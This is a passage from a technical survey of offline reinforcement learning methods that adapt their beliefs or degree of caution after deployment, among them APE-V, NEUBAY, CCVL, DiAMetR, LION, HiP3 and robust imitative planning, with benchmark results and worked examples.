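APE-V had the highest success rate. Using only the run-time update, on an ensemble trained without beliefs, did much better than the methods that could not adapt, but not as well as APE-V. The agent without belief training tried doors from most to least likely, while APE-V tended to try nearby doors first and so wasted less time walking. Training on updated beliefs should produce this kind of saving, because the value of a first attempt then takes into account the time needed for the next one.

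The adaptive policy could often escape even when only one of the five members had read the image correctly. Averaging the members' values worked less well once most members were wrong. The conservative agent got worse quickly as more members were wrong, because one badly mistaken member was enough to make the correct door look uncertain. It did worse overall than a single member acting alone.

The room is an easy test of adaptation because a failed attempt uses up a few steps, the locked door is clear evidence, and the agent can always walk back.

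The second test used mazes from Procgen, a benchmark that generates game levels automatically. The agent sees the whole maze from above and has 500 steps to move a mouse to a piece of cheese. The logs contained moves in all four directions from every position in the training mazes, so the only missing information was about mazes the agent had never seen. The table gives the share of mazes solved.

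| Method | Unseen mazes, 200 training mazes | Unseen mazes, 1,000 training mazes |
|---|---|---|
| No ensemble | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| Conservative ensemble | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| APE-V | 0.31 | 0.79 |

All three methods solved at least 92 per cent of the mazes they had trained on. Conservatism made no difference on unseen mazes, while adaptation helped more when there were fewer training mazes and therefore more to be uncertain about. The improvement from 0.75 to 0.79 is no larger than the 0.04 margin the researchers report for those results, which are averages over four training runs. With 200 training mazes the improvement is clearer, but the agent still failed in more than two thirds of new mazes. The ensemble had only two members here, so the policy could only shift weight between two value functions.

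### Small gains on standard benchmarks

D4RL is a widely used collection of offline datasets, many of them from simulated walking and running robots. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches a random policy and 100 an expert one. For these tasks, Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues built APE-V on SAC-N, a conservative method that trains $N$ Q-functions and uses the lowest of their values. Each member of APE-V's ensemble was a SAC-N agent with a different $N$, so the belief ranged over agents that were all pessimistic, but to different degrees.

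On five datasets from a moderately skilled agent, APE-V scored 0.7 to 4.2 points higher than SAC-N on four and 3.3 points lower on the fifth. On three datasets that included expert demonstrations, it scored 1.3 to 6 points lower, although the paper describes the two methods as equivalent there. The researchers attribute the small gains to a lack of distinct possibilities in such datasets. Adaptation still appeared to have some effect, because on data from a two-legged walker the adaptive policy earned a higher average return than any single ensemble member did alone.

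### Methods that kept some conservatism

A posterior over whole environments is harder to learn than one over Q-functions, but it lets a policy act in each learned model, make mistakes there and learn to correct them. In 2021, *Offline Model-based Adaptable Policy Learning* introduced one such method, MAPLE, which trains a policy with memory in an ensemble of learned models. The aim was for the policy to adapt in regions the data does not support instead of avoiding them. According to Ni, Derman and colleagues, though, MAPLE also penalises uncertainty, limits each imagined run to 20 steps and ends it earlier if the state leaves a fixed range.

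*Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization* (2022) introduces another Bayesian method, CBOP. It can estimate an action's value from the Q-function alone or from several steps in a learned model followed by the Q-function. CBOP uses an ensemble of 20 models to weight these estimates by their uncertainty, then takes a cautious lower bound on the result. It uses its posterior only to improve training targets, so the policy has no belief to update after deployment.

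MoDAP (2024) trains a policy with memory and without an uncertainty penalty. It keeps adjusting its models while the policy learns so that they stay different from one another. Ni, Derman and colleagues object that this departs from the Bayesian objective, which requires a fixed posterior. The logs do not change during training, so the probabilities of the candidate environments should not change either.

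### How NEUBAY trains its policy

NEUBAY keeps its models fixed and drops the penalty. It first trains 128 neural networks on the logs to predict the next state and reward, and keeps the 100 with the smallest errors on held-out data. To create a practice run, it takes the beginning of a real run from the logs, picks one of the 100 models at random and has the policy continue the run in that model. The policy then learns from both real and simulated steps.

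Each imagined run uses the same model from start to finish. Many earlier methods switch to a randomly chosen model at every step, so the policy gains nothing from remembering earlier steps. For example, if one model simulates worn brakes and another simulates new ones, random switching makes a long stop at one corner useless for predicting the next. When the model stays fixed, a policy that brakes earlier after a long stop collects more reward, so training reinforces this behaviour.

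The policy is a recurrent network, which stores a set of numbers and updates them at each step from the latest state, action and reward. It learns to store whatever improves the return across the 100 models, without being explicitly trained to represent a belief. The deployed policy no longer needs those models, so it is lighter than APE-V at run time. However, it is harder to inspect, because an engineer can read APE-V's weights to see which member it currently favours, while the numbers in a recurrent network have no labels.

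### Why longer imagined runs reduce overestimation

Without a penalty, the Q-function can again assign high values to actions that are not in the logs. Ni, Derman and colleagues found that long imagined runs, which researchers usually avoid, are an effective remedy.

An imagined run of $H$ steps in effect gives its first action the target

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1} \gamma^j\, \hat r_{t+j+1} + \gamma^H\, Q(\hat h_{t+H}, \hat a_{t+H}),$$

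where $\hat r$ is a reward that the model predicts and $\hat h_{t+H}$ is the history up to the end of the run. The Q-function supplies only the last term. If $\delta_j$ is the size of the training error at each step and $\epsilon$ is the Q-function's error at the end of the run, the error in the first action's value is at most

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1} \gamma^j \delta_j + \gamma^H \epsilon.$$

Suppose the Q-function is 100 points too high at the end of a run and $\gamma = 0.99$. This error makes the estimated value of the first action 95 points too high if the run lasts 5 steps, 53 points if it lasts 64, 8 points if it lasts 256, and less than 1 point if it lasts 512.

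With short runs, some states may also appear only at the end of a run. Training uses the Q-function's values for those states as targets but never corrects them, so an inflated value can persist and spread to earlier states.

However, the bound treats the learned model as the real environment, and small errors in the model's predictions compound as the run goes on. Two measures keep these errors under control. One is layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each network to a fixed overall size. This limits how far the predicted state can move in one step, so its drift over $H$ steps grows at most in proportion to $H$. In 18 tests of prediction error, the worst errors grew explosively in 16 without layer normalisation and in none with it.

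The other measure NEUBAY takes is to stop an imagined run when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the logs. MOPO lowers the reward for entering an uncertain region, whereas NEUBAY ends the run there and still counts the Q-function's value for the last state. In 21 of 23 tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps, the 75th percentile of imagined run length was between 64 and 512 steps, depending on the task, and the longest runs lasted between 256 and 1,000 steps.

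Lower thresholds made NEUBAY perform much worse. When it stopped runs at a level of disagreement that 10 per cent of the logged steps exceeded, most runs lasted about 1 to 10 steps, and the average score on 12 D4RL walking and running datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5. When training failed this way, the Q-functions greatly overestimated the returns. A fixed length of 256 steps usually worked much better than 3 or 10, but not as well as letting the disagreement set the length.

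The threshold also limits what the policy can practise. If the candidate models all predict different things in a certain street, imagined runs end shortly after entering it. The policy then gets little training in working out which model is right, even though a belief would be most useful in that street.

### Scores against conservative methods

Ni, Derman and colleagues compared NEUBAY with conservative methods on 33 datasets. NeoRL has the same kinds of walking and running robots as D4RL, but its data come from more predictable policies and so are less varied. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot is rewarded only when it reaches its goal in a maze, and in Adroit, a robot arm manipulates objects. The table compares NEUBAY's average scores with those of the best conservative method that also learns a model.

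| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative model-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| NeoRL walking and running | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 (MoMo) |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

NEUBAY was behind on every average. On Adroit, ReBRAC, a conservative method without a model, did better still, with 35.2. But NEUBAY had the highest score on 7 of the 33 datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. On one dataset from the two-legged walker, it scored 106.4, against 95.5 for the best earlier method. NEUBAY also did better than the other Bayesian methods on most tasks. On D4RL walking and running, MAPLE averaged 61.3, MoDAP 74.5 and CBOP 79.3. CBOP came within a point of NEUBAY, even though its policy has no belief to update.

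The researchers tuned NEUBAY for each dataset by checking its performance in the test environment, which is common in this field, so its scores may overstate how well it would work on a robot that gets no trial runs.

The averages don't show how NEUBAY's performance varied with the type of dataset. Its score was the highest, or statistically indistinguishable from the highest, on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets, such as recordings of random movement. It met the same standard on 5 of 7 datasets with medium quality and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage.

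The strong results on poor data support the Bayesian argument, since there is little to gain from imitating random movement. Under the theorem of Ni, Derman and colleagues, the advantage is largest when the data leaves out important parts of the environment, provided that the true environment is among the candidates. Narrow data may not meet that condition, because if a hundred networks have all trained on nearly identical runs, none of them may be accurate about anything else. The researchers suggest that limits in modelling the posterior may have caused the weak results on narrow data.

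Restoring a penalty didn't solve the problem in general. Small penalties left the average score on the D4RL walking and running tasks almost unchanged, at 79.8 or 80.4 depending on the penalty's size, and the largest penalty tried lowered it to 57.4. Individual datasets improved a great deal, but each needed a different penalty.

NEUBAY failed almost completely on the two datasets from the largest AntMaze layout. The robot often stayed near the start or ran into nearby walls. It receives no reward until it reaches the goal, so a policy that never gets there in imagined rollouts has no reward from which to learn how to use its belief about the maze.

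### How much of the gain comes from memory

NEUBAY differs from conservative methods in several ways, so its scores alone do not show that adaptation is responsible. Comparing it with the version without memory, described in the previous section, gives better evidence. That version's average score was 4.3 points lower than NEUBAY's on D4RL's walking and running tasks but 2.1 points higher on NeoRL.

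Nearly all the evidence in the D4RL average that memory helps comes from one dataset, recorded during the training of a one-legged hopper. Removing the history lowered the score on that dataset from 110.6 to 47.2. Across the other 11 datasets, the memoryless version averaged slightly higher, at 78.4 against 77.4.

The results also divide by robot. D4RL and NeoRL together have seven datasets for each of three robots:

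| Robot | Datasets where memory helped | Datasets where the memoryless version did better |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 7 | 0 |
| Two-legged walker | 2 | 5 |
| Simulated cheetah | 1 | 6 |

Some of these differences are under a point, and scores vary widely between training runs, so the counts are only a rough guide. Still, they make it hard to attribute NEUBAY's performance on walking and running tasks mainly to adaptation. The memoryless version also trained without a penalty, on long imagined runs in the same 100 models. It can't update a belief during an episode, so those features must account for most of its score.

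Ni, Derman and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is mild in these tasks and that the current state may often be enough to infer which model the policy is in, so the policy would need no memory to act correctly. The best action may also be much the same in all the models, so identifying the right one would bring little benefit.

In AntMaze, by contrast, the policy almost never reached the goal without its history. The researchers attribute this to the policy being very uncertain about the maze's layout and having to gather information about it over time. That fits the theory, and the effect is too large to dismiss. But memory may also make the goal easier to find during training, for instance by helping the policy avoid places it has already searched. The experiment does not separate that benefit from that of updating a belief after deployment.

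The locked-doors experiment gives more direct evidence, because the agent visibly changes its choice when a door fails to open. It also tests the run-time update separately from the training. A comparable test for NEUBAY would be to replace the history with one from a different environment halfway through an episode and check whether the policy's actions change accordingly.

These experiments test how policies handle gaps in the coverage of their training data. The robots in D4RL and NeoRL act in the same simulated environments that produced the logs, and the new Procgen mazes come from the same generator as the old ones. A policy that can distinguish between 100 models of an undamaged robot may not have learned to recognise a damaged one.

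### Bayes-adaptive training for language models

*Beyond Markovian* (2025) applies the Bayesian argument to language models that solve problems by writing out their reasoning. Such models sometimes try an approach, detect an error and go back. The paper examines when reinforcement learning would encourage this behaviour, known in the paper as reflective exploration.

In the standard setup, the state is the text so far, and the best policy for a known training problem goes straight to the right answer. Backtracking uses extra tokens (pieces of words). With a discount factor of 0.99 per token and a reward of 1, a correct answer after 100 tokens is worth 0.37. If the model first makes a mistake and takes another 50 tokens to correct it, the answer is worth 0.22. Training therefore favours the direct solution, even though the model will not have learned the direct solution to a new problem.

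A Bayes-adaptive objective averages over several possibilities about which solution is correct, so the best policy can be to try one approach and switch if it fails, as it is for the agent in the locked room. This does not show that ordinary training prevents backtracking. *Beyond Markovian* acknowledges that backtracking may carry no penalty when there is neither a discount nor a length limit, though even then training may not produce it. The benefit depends on feedback. A failed software test can rule out an approach, but if nothing in the text contradicts a wrong step, the model gets no evidence for changing its belief.

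Posterior sampling is a simpler way to act on a belief. The agent draws a hypothesis about its environment at random, weighted by probability, acts as if it were true, and then updates its belief. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) reports that Arumugam and Griffiths built a language-model agent this way in 2025, and that it explored efficiently in the word-guessing game Wordle. The method organises the agent's steps and requires no Bayes-adaptive training.

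Posterior sampling falls short of the Bayes-optimal policy because it never acts purely to gain information. Suppose the remaining candidates in Wordle are "fight", "light", "might", "night", "right" and "sight". A posterior sampler guesses them one at a time and needs 3.5 guesses on average. A Bayes-optimal player could first guess "films", which cannot be the answer but tests four of the possible first letters at once, and would need about 2.2 guesses on average, including the first.

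## Policies that change their degree of caution while acting

The right amount of caution is hard to know in advance. The best penalty for NEUBAY, for example, differed between datasets, and finding it took trial runs in the test environment, which may be too dangerous with a real robot. An alternative is to train a policy for many degrees of caution at once and have it choose among them after deployment. The policy then has to estimate only one number, which is easier than identifying its environment.

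A policy whose caution varies between states is not necessarily adaptive in this sense. *UNIQ* (2026) favours lower value estimates in states where its uncertainty is high, but only during offline training, so nothing that happens after deployment changes how cautious it is.

### A value for every level of confidence

Hong, Kumar and Levine (2022), in *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced confidence-conditioned value learning (CCVL), which gives the Q-function an extra input, $\delta$, between 0 and 1. They define

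$$Q(s,a,\delta) = \sup\left\{q : \Pr\left[Q^*(s,a) \ge q\right] \ge 1-\delta\right\},$$

where $Q^*$ is the true value of the action if the agent behaves optimally afterwards. So $Q(s,a,\delta)$ is the highest lower bound that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The probability refers to the luck of which events ended up in the logs. A small $\delta$ demands a safer bound and therefore gives a lower value.

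If the states and actions are few enough to count, the bound comes from subtracting a margin of $\alpha\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n(s,a)}$ from the usual training target, where $n(s,a)$ is the number of times action $a$ appears in the logs for state $s$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1, a drive consists of a single decision, and the robot can keep to the sidewalk or cross a plaza.

| Action | Estimated value | Samples | Bound at $\delta=0.1$ | Bound at $\delta=0.5$ |
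|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep to the sidewalk | 1.0 | 100 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| B: cross the plaza | 1.5 | 4 | 0.74 | 1.08 |

The robot keeps to the sidewalk at $\delta=0.1$ and crosses the plaza at $\delta=0.5$, switching at a $\delta$ of about 0.21. CQL, whose penalty has a fixed strength, would make the same choice every day.

CCVL learns all these bounds in one network by drawing a random $\delta$ for each training update. The target for a given $\delta$ can use the bound from a more cautious level if that bound is higher, which keeps the values from falling as $\delta$ rises.

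Counting doesn't work for camera images, since the robot almost never sees the same image twice. Hong and colleagues tried to estimate the counts from the network's internal features, but the estimates could not reliably distinguish logged actions from unlogged ones in the same state. Estimated counts of states alone worked better. Their practical version therefore uses CQL's regulariser and makes it stronger where states are rare and $\delta$ is small. They proved that this version bounds the value of the best action in each state, but not of every action, and their proof covers only values stored in a table. Whether the bounds hold with neural networks is an open question.

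### Choosing the level from past predictions

During execution, CCVL keeps a belief over a set of values of $\delta$. Like APE-V, it checks each candidate against what happened. The error of level $\delta$ at step $t$ is

$$e_t(\delta) = \hat Q(s_t,a_t,\delta) - r_t - \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s_{t+1},a',\delta),$$

and the belief is proportional to $\exp\left(-\sum_t e_t(\delta)^2\right)$. (The formula printed in the paper lacks the exponential and the minus sign, but its text treats the squared errors as a stand-in for a log-likelihood, which implies both.) The policy draws a $\delta$ from this belief and takes the action with the highest value at that level.

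Suppose the robot considers only the two levels in the table, with equal weights, and receives a reward of 0.5 for crossing the plaza. The cautious level predicted 0.74 and the bold one 1.08, so their squared errors are 0.06 and 0.34. The cautious level's weight rises from 50 to 57 per cent, and after ten such crossings it would be 94 per cent.

One weakness of this scheme is its use of a single number for the whole environment. If a drive along the sidewalk earns 1.0, as estimated, the bold level's prediction of 0.92 is slightly closer than the cautious level's 0.85. About 18 uneventful sidewalk drives would therefore cancel the evidence from one bad crossing, even though they contain no information about the plaza. The sum also gives the first drive as much weight as the latest, so after a thousand dry drives the belief could be slow to change when there is ice.

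### CCVL on a grid and on Atari games

Hong and colleagues first used a grid of 8 by 8 cells with walls, lava and a goal. The agent slipped in an unintended direction 30 per cent of the time in the training data but only 15 per cent of the time in the test, which made short routes past the lava safer. With a strong enough penalty, CQL kept to a longer route that was common in the data. CCVL became less cautious over ten test runs and found the short route. The experiment did not test the harder case, in which a policy has to detect that its usual behaviour has become dangerous.

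The main test used 17 Atari video games and three sets of recordings of an agent learning to play them. Two sets were random samples of 1 and 5 per cent of the recordings, and the third was the first 10 per cent, recorded when the agent still played badly. On the scale below, 0 is random play and 100 is the score of a standard deep Q-network. Each figure is the average of the middle half of the results, over five training runs. CCVL's scores include episodes in which its belief had not yet settled.

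| Method | 1% sample | 5% sample | First 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| REM (ensemble, no conservative penalty) | 16.5 | 60.2 | 73.8 |
| CQL | 56.9 | 105.7 | 65.8 |
| Ordinary ensemble, member chosen at run time | 15.2 | 57.2 | 75.3 |
| CCVL with $\delta$ fixed before the test | 56.2 | 105.9 | 64.7 |
| CCVL | 59.1 | 110.1 | 77.8 |

The fourth row is the most useful comparison because it differs from CCVL only in keeping $\delta$ fixed. Adapting $\delta$ added 3 to 4 points on the random samples, where the confidence intervals overlap, and 13 points on the early recordings, where they do not. CCVL's average was higher than the fixed version's in 41 of 51 game-by-game comparisons, though many of the differences are small.

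CQL did well on the random samples and REM on the early recordings, so neither level of caution was right for all three. CCVL matched or beat the better of the two each time, without any information about which kind of data it had. The ordinary ensemble also chose among its members at run time, but gained little because they were all roughly equally conservative.

CCVL can also learn upper bounds, for use when training continues after deployment. The policy picks the action with the highest upper bound, but only among actions whose lower bound is at least a fraction $\beta$ of the highest lower bound. At $\delta=0.1$, crossing the plaza has an upper bound of 2.26. The robot would try it with $\beta=0.8$, but with $\beta=0.9$ the crossing's lower bound of 0.74 would be too low. After further training on five games, this version had the best score in four. In Asterix its score rose from 25.9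 to 159.5, while CQL's rose from 18.6 to 52.7.

### Policies prepared for different amounts of change

*Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Ajay, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) introduces DiAMetR, a method that adjusts how much the policy expects its tasks to differ from those in training. It builds on meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a policy with memory (a meta-policy) on many tasks so that it can learn a new one within a few episodes (together called a meta-episode). But a meta-policy trained only on deliveries within 500 metres of the depot may become very good at searching that area for an unmarked address and never look farther.

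Distributional robustness prepares for this by training against the worst mix of tasks within some distance of the training mix:

$$\min_{\pi} \; \max_{q \,:\, D(p \,\|\, q) \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T} \sim q}\left[\mathrm{Regret}(\pi, \mathcal{T})\right].$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of training tasks, $q$ is any other distribution, $D$ measures how far apart they are, and the regret is the shortfall from the best policy for task $\mathcal{T}$. The radius $\epsilon$ sets how much change the meta-policy is trained to handle. During training, an adversary moves weight towards tasks on which the meta-policy does badly. For tasks outside the training range, a generative model generates new rewards or dynamics. Ajay and colleagues point out that a wider radius makes the meta-policy explore more broadly, whereas ordinary robust training makes a policy act more conservatively.

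Nobody knows the right $\epsilon$ beforehand, so DiAMetR trains a population of meta-policies with radii $0 = \epsilon_1 < \epsilon_2 < \dots < \epsilon_M$. A theoretical result shows that a radius that is too small or too large adds regret in a simplified problem, where the agent has to find a hidden goal and regret is the average number of exploratory episodes it needs. With a series of radii, the nearest one differs from the right $\epsilon$ by no more than the gap between neighbours.

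Suppose there are 100 possible goals, and training concentrated on ten of them near the depot. The table uses the formula in their proof to show the average number of exploratory episodes when different shares of the goals lie among the other 90.

| Share of distant goals the policy prepared for | Actual share 1% | Actual share 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17 | 88 |
| 20% | 26 | 50 |
| 90% (searches everywhere equally) | 100 | 100 |

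After deployment, Thompson sampling, which is posterior sampling applied to a bandit, chooses among the meta-policies and treats each one as an arm.

Ajay and colleagues tested DiAMetR on simulated vehicles, a four-legged robot and robot arms. In most tasks the goal's location was unknown, and in one an unknown wind pushed the robot off course. The four-legged robot, for instance, trained with goals up to 0.5 units away and was tested with goals up to 0.7 units away. DiAMetR matched or beat three other meta-learning methods throughout. Its performance fell as the shift grew, but its lead widened. The other methods hardly improved with further training on the same number of test episodes.

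The adaptive choice also did better than always using a medium radius or the widest one, except in a version of the four-legged robot's task that rewarded every step towards the goal, where a medium radius did just as well. This is probably because a robot that gets feedback on its progress has less need to search broadly.

### The cost of a trial

DiAMetR had 250 meta-episodes to choose a meta-policy. For the simplest vehicle, that meant 500 episodes of 60 steps, or 30,000 steps. A standard algorithm needed over a million steps to learn new tasks of the same kind, so this is fast for reinforcement learning, though slow for a delivery company. If a fifth of 500 drives used a meta-policy that fails half the time, the search would include 50 failed deliveries, which could be accidents.

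The robot also has to use one meta-policy for the whole meta-episode in each trial. The meta-policy can still react to what it meets, but the robot can't switch to another before the trial ends, even if the first minute shows that the radius was badly wrong. Thompson sampling guarantees only that the average loss per trial shrinks towards zero as trials accumulate, which doesn't rule out a single bad trial that wrecks the robot.

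The method also assumes that the shift is unknown but fixed. Tasks may differ from one another, but they must keep coming from the same distribution. If the deliveries move to a new district after 200 drives, the results from those drives still count in favour of a meta-policy that may no longer be suitable.

### Letting a person set the level

Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2022), in *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, left the choice to the person in charge of the machine. Their method, LION, trains a policy $\pi(s,\lambda)$ to maximise

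$$\sum_t \gamma^t\left[\lambda\, e(s_t,a_t) - (1-\lambda)\, p(a_t)\right],$$

where $e$ is the lowest reward that any model in an ensemble predicts, and $p$ is the squared distance between the policy's action and the one the original operators would have taken. At $\lambda=0$ the policy imitates the operators, and at $\lambda=1$ it pursues predicted reward alone. Training draws a new $\lambda$ for each imagined run, mostly close to 0 or 1, because the extremes are harder to learn than the blends between them.

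Swazinna and colleagues suggest starting with $\lambda = 0$, where the user can check that the machine behaves as before, and then raising $\lambda$ in small steps until performance drops or the user becomes uncomfortable with the behaviour. The user can go back to an earlier setting at once, without retraining.

This only works if small changes in $\lambda$ have small effects. Separate MOPO policies trained with slightly different penalties often behaved very differently. LION's single network has to blend smoothly from one setting to the next, and its returns usually rose to one peak and then fell as $\lambda$ increased. On a simulated industrial control task, raising $\lambda$ in steps of 0.05 until the return dropped led to final settings of 1.0, 0.2 and 0.35 on three datasets, so no single value fixed in advance would have suited all three.

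On 13 of 16 industrial datasets, at least one setting of $\lambda$ matched or beat the best earlier method. But the researchers found those settings by trying the whole range in the test environment, so the figure shows what a user could reach after trying many settings, not what they would get at first. LION also has no Q-function, so it is limited to tasks whose outcomes its models can predict from start to finish.

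One person can't keep adjusting $\lambda$ by hand for fifty robots. *Automatic Trade-off Adaptation in Offline RL* (Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler, 2023) automates the adjustment with AutoLION, which brings back the need for trials. The paper compares, on 19 datasets, seven ways to search for $\lambda$ after deployment. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 and stopping once the return fell below the operators' level almost never did worse than the operators and ended with good returns, but it needed many evaluations and did much worse when few were allowed. A method that spreads its trials across the range of $\lambda$ handled a small number of evaluations better but more often underperformed the operators during the search.

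### Recent successors

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 still use a bandit to pick among policies. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) trains walking policies for a four-legged robot at different CVaR levels, then chooses one for each episode when the dynamics are unknown.

HiP3, from *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), selects a policy at every step. Its offline stage produces a pool of policies, ranging from optimistic ones that maximise predicted reward to pessimistic ones that minimise the model's uncertainty. After deployment, a bandit predicts each policy's immediate reward from the current state, adds a bonus for policies it has rarely tried in similar states, and runs the policy with the highest total. The selected policy continues to train.

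The tests used 12 D4RL datasets from walking and running robots, with 100,000 steps of further training. When the task was the same as in the data, HiP3 averaged 88.6, against 71.9 for the next best of the main comparison methods. When gravity, friction, noise and rewards had changed, it averaged 77.3, against 59.4. The runner-up in both cases was an algorithm trained from scratch without offline data. Continued training accounts for part of HiP3's score, but choosing a policy by state did better on most tasks than using one policy from the same pool throughout. On the changed tasks, the most-used policy ran for only 42 per cent of steps on average.

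In the experiment that motivated HiP3, the most pessimistic policy did best when the task was unchanged, and the most optimistic did best after the dynamics and rewards changed. This suggests a weakness in conservative methods. Pessimism here means staying where a model trained on the logs has low estimated uncertainty, and after a change the model's predictions can be wrong even where that estimate is low. However, the experiment used simulated robots that continue training and can fall over without damage, so it does not justify bolder driving by a robot with worn brakes.

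HiP3 has two weaknesses that would matter on a street. First, its performance dips at the start of further training, as it does with earlier methods. Second, the bandit learns from immediate rewards, so it can credit a policy for speeding towards a crossing even if that leads to a collision a second later, when another policy is acting.

Some navigation methods set the CVaR level with a formula instead of a search. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026) describes one that lowers the level as obstacles come closer, and another, ART-IQN, that sets it from the lower tail of the predicted returns. Both react at once and need no trial runs. The paper objects that someone has to write the formula beforehand and that the signal it uses may miss a hidden danger. Hong and colleagues note that methods that learn a distribution of returns capture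 only aleatoric uncertainty, so ART-IQN may slow the robot on wet leaves but not on the untried grating.

In another approach, a person sets the tolerable harm and data determine how cautious the policy must be to stay within it. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) chooses a setting for the policy in each round so that the expected loss stays below a limit. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) caps the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under a safe one, and uses calibration data to set the cap. If the safe policy crosses the plaza on 1 per cent of drives and the cap is 3, the new policy's probability of crossing cannot exceed 3 per cent, before any rescaling. Both methods assume a fallback policy whose risk is already below the limit, but a change in the environment, such as worn brakes, can make that policy unsafe.

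*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) also lets users set the degree of caution. It trains one language model across a range of risk levels, and the user can select a level with each prompt.

### Fast evidence and slow evidence

| Method | What sets the caution | Evidence | Earliest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCVL | A belief over $\delta$ | Errors of past value predictions | Next step |
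| DiAMetR | Thompson sampling | Returns from whole meta-episodes | Next meta-episode |
| LION | A person | Whatever the person observes | Any step |
| AutoLION | A search procedure | Returns at each setting tried | Next evaluation |
| HiP3 | A bandit that uses the current state | Immediate rewards | Next step |
| Obstacle-distance rule | A formula written in advance | Distance to obstacles | Next step |

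Returns from whole episodes measure what the designer cares about, but the robot has to complete an episode to get each one. Prediction errors and immediate rewards are available at every step but are less reliable guides. A cautious value function may predict the last ten steps well by luck, and a reckless policy may earn more reward on each of those steps. The obstacle rule is the only automatic method in the table that can slow the robot before anything has gone wrong, but it protects only against the danger its author anticipated.

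Adjustable caution is now fairly uncontroversial. Even Ni, Jain and colleagues, who argue against putting conservatism first, cite LION's adjustable setting as a way to change the degree of caution after deployment. There is less evidence that policies can adjust their caution automatically. In the experiments on CCVL, DiAMetR, LION and HiP3, any change to the environment came before the policy started to act, so they don't show whether a policy that has learned to be bold would become cautious again in time if the environment became dangerous while it was acting.

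## Planning that avoids or returns from unfamiliar situations

CCVL, DiAMetR and HiP3 choose among whole policies or levels of caution. A planner instead predicts where each possible course of action would lead and picks the best one before the robot moves. If the planner also considers how well the training data support each predicted future, the robot can avoid unfamiliar situations.

### Scoring plans by what an expert would do

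*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) introduced robust imitative planning (RIP) for self-driving cars. RIP is an imitation learning method that learns from recordings of expert drivers, without rewards, but a planner trained on rewards could treat uncertainty in the same way.

A plan $y$ is a series of future positions. RIP trains an ensemble of $K$ models, and model $k$ estimates the likelihood $q_k(y \mid x)$ that an expert who saw the scene $x$ would drive that plan. The signal of distributional shift is the variance of the models' scores,

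$$u(y) = \mathrm{Var}_k\left[\log q_k(y \mid x)\right],$$

which is low in scenes like those in the recordings and high elsewhere.

RIP combines the models' scores for each plan, adds a term that rewards ending near the goal, and searches for the plan with the highest total. It combines the scores by taking either the lowest (the worst-case rule) or the average. Suppose the delivery robot meets a kind of roadworks that isn't in its logs, and three models score three plans. A one-point difference in score is a factor of about 2.7 in likelihood.

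| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing left | −1 | −2 | −8 | −3.7 | −8 | 9.6 |
| Swing right | −9 | −1 | −8 | −6.0 | −9 | 12.7 |
| Slow down and keep to the kerb | −4 | −5 | −4 | −4.3 | −5 | 0.2 |

The robot would swing left using model 1 alone and right using model 2 alone. The average rule also selects the left swing, because two good scores outweigh the bad one from model 3. The worst-case rule selects the plan that keeps to the kerb, the only one that no model rates as very unlikely. However, a low score from one badly trained model can make this rule reject a good plan. Filos and colleagues suggest CVaR, which averages over the lowest scores, as a less strict alternative.

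The first test used nuScenes, a set of real driving recordings. In Boston, the worst-case rule chose paths that were on average 3.29 metres from the recorded ones, compared with 3.39 metres for the average rule and 3.64 metres for a single model of the same type. An incautious rule, which relies on the most favourable model, also beat the single model, at 3.53 metres. About a third of the worst-case rule's improvement over the single model may therefore come simply from having several models. Nobody drove the planned paths, and the researchers say they cannot guarantee that the test scenes involved any distributional shift.

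CARNOVEL is a second test, built to confirm this. Planners trained on recordings from one town in the CARLA driving simulator had to drive through kinds of scenes missing from those recordings. The table gives the share of drives that reached the destination without an accident or traffic violation.

| Scene | Single model | Average rule | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns at unusual angles | 74% | 84% | 87% |
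| Hills | 70% | 98% | 88% |
| Busy town | 47% | 65% | 63% |
| Roundabouts | 20% | 38% | 42% |

RIP recovered well on hills and unusual turns, but it failed on most roundabouts and on more than a third of drives in the busy town. Each kind of scene had only 4 to 11 routes, and the standard errors were as high as 23 percentage points, so the table does not show which of the two rules is better.

The team also examined 50 scenes in which RIP crashed. The variance four seconds before the crash was a useful warning, whereas the single model's likelihood gave no useful warning of that model's own crashes. RIP could therefore often detect trouble that it could not plan a way out of. In such cases, a variant called AdaRIP queries an expert driver.

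The range of plans also matters. When the team limited the search to a library of 64 typical expert paths, planning was 20 times faster and worked just as well in familiar scenes, but the library did not help in unfamiliar ones.

### Looking past the end of the plan

A planner that checks only a fixed number of steps ahead can choose a plan whose steps are all familiar from the data but that ends in a state where every further action is unfamiliar. Kang, Gradu and colleagues showed in *Lyapunov Density Models* (2022) that this can happen even if the planner predicts the environment perfectly and knows exactly how common each action is in the data.

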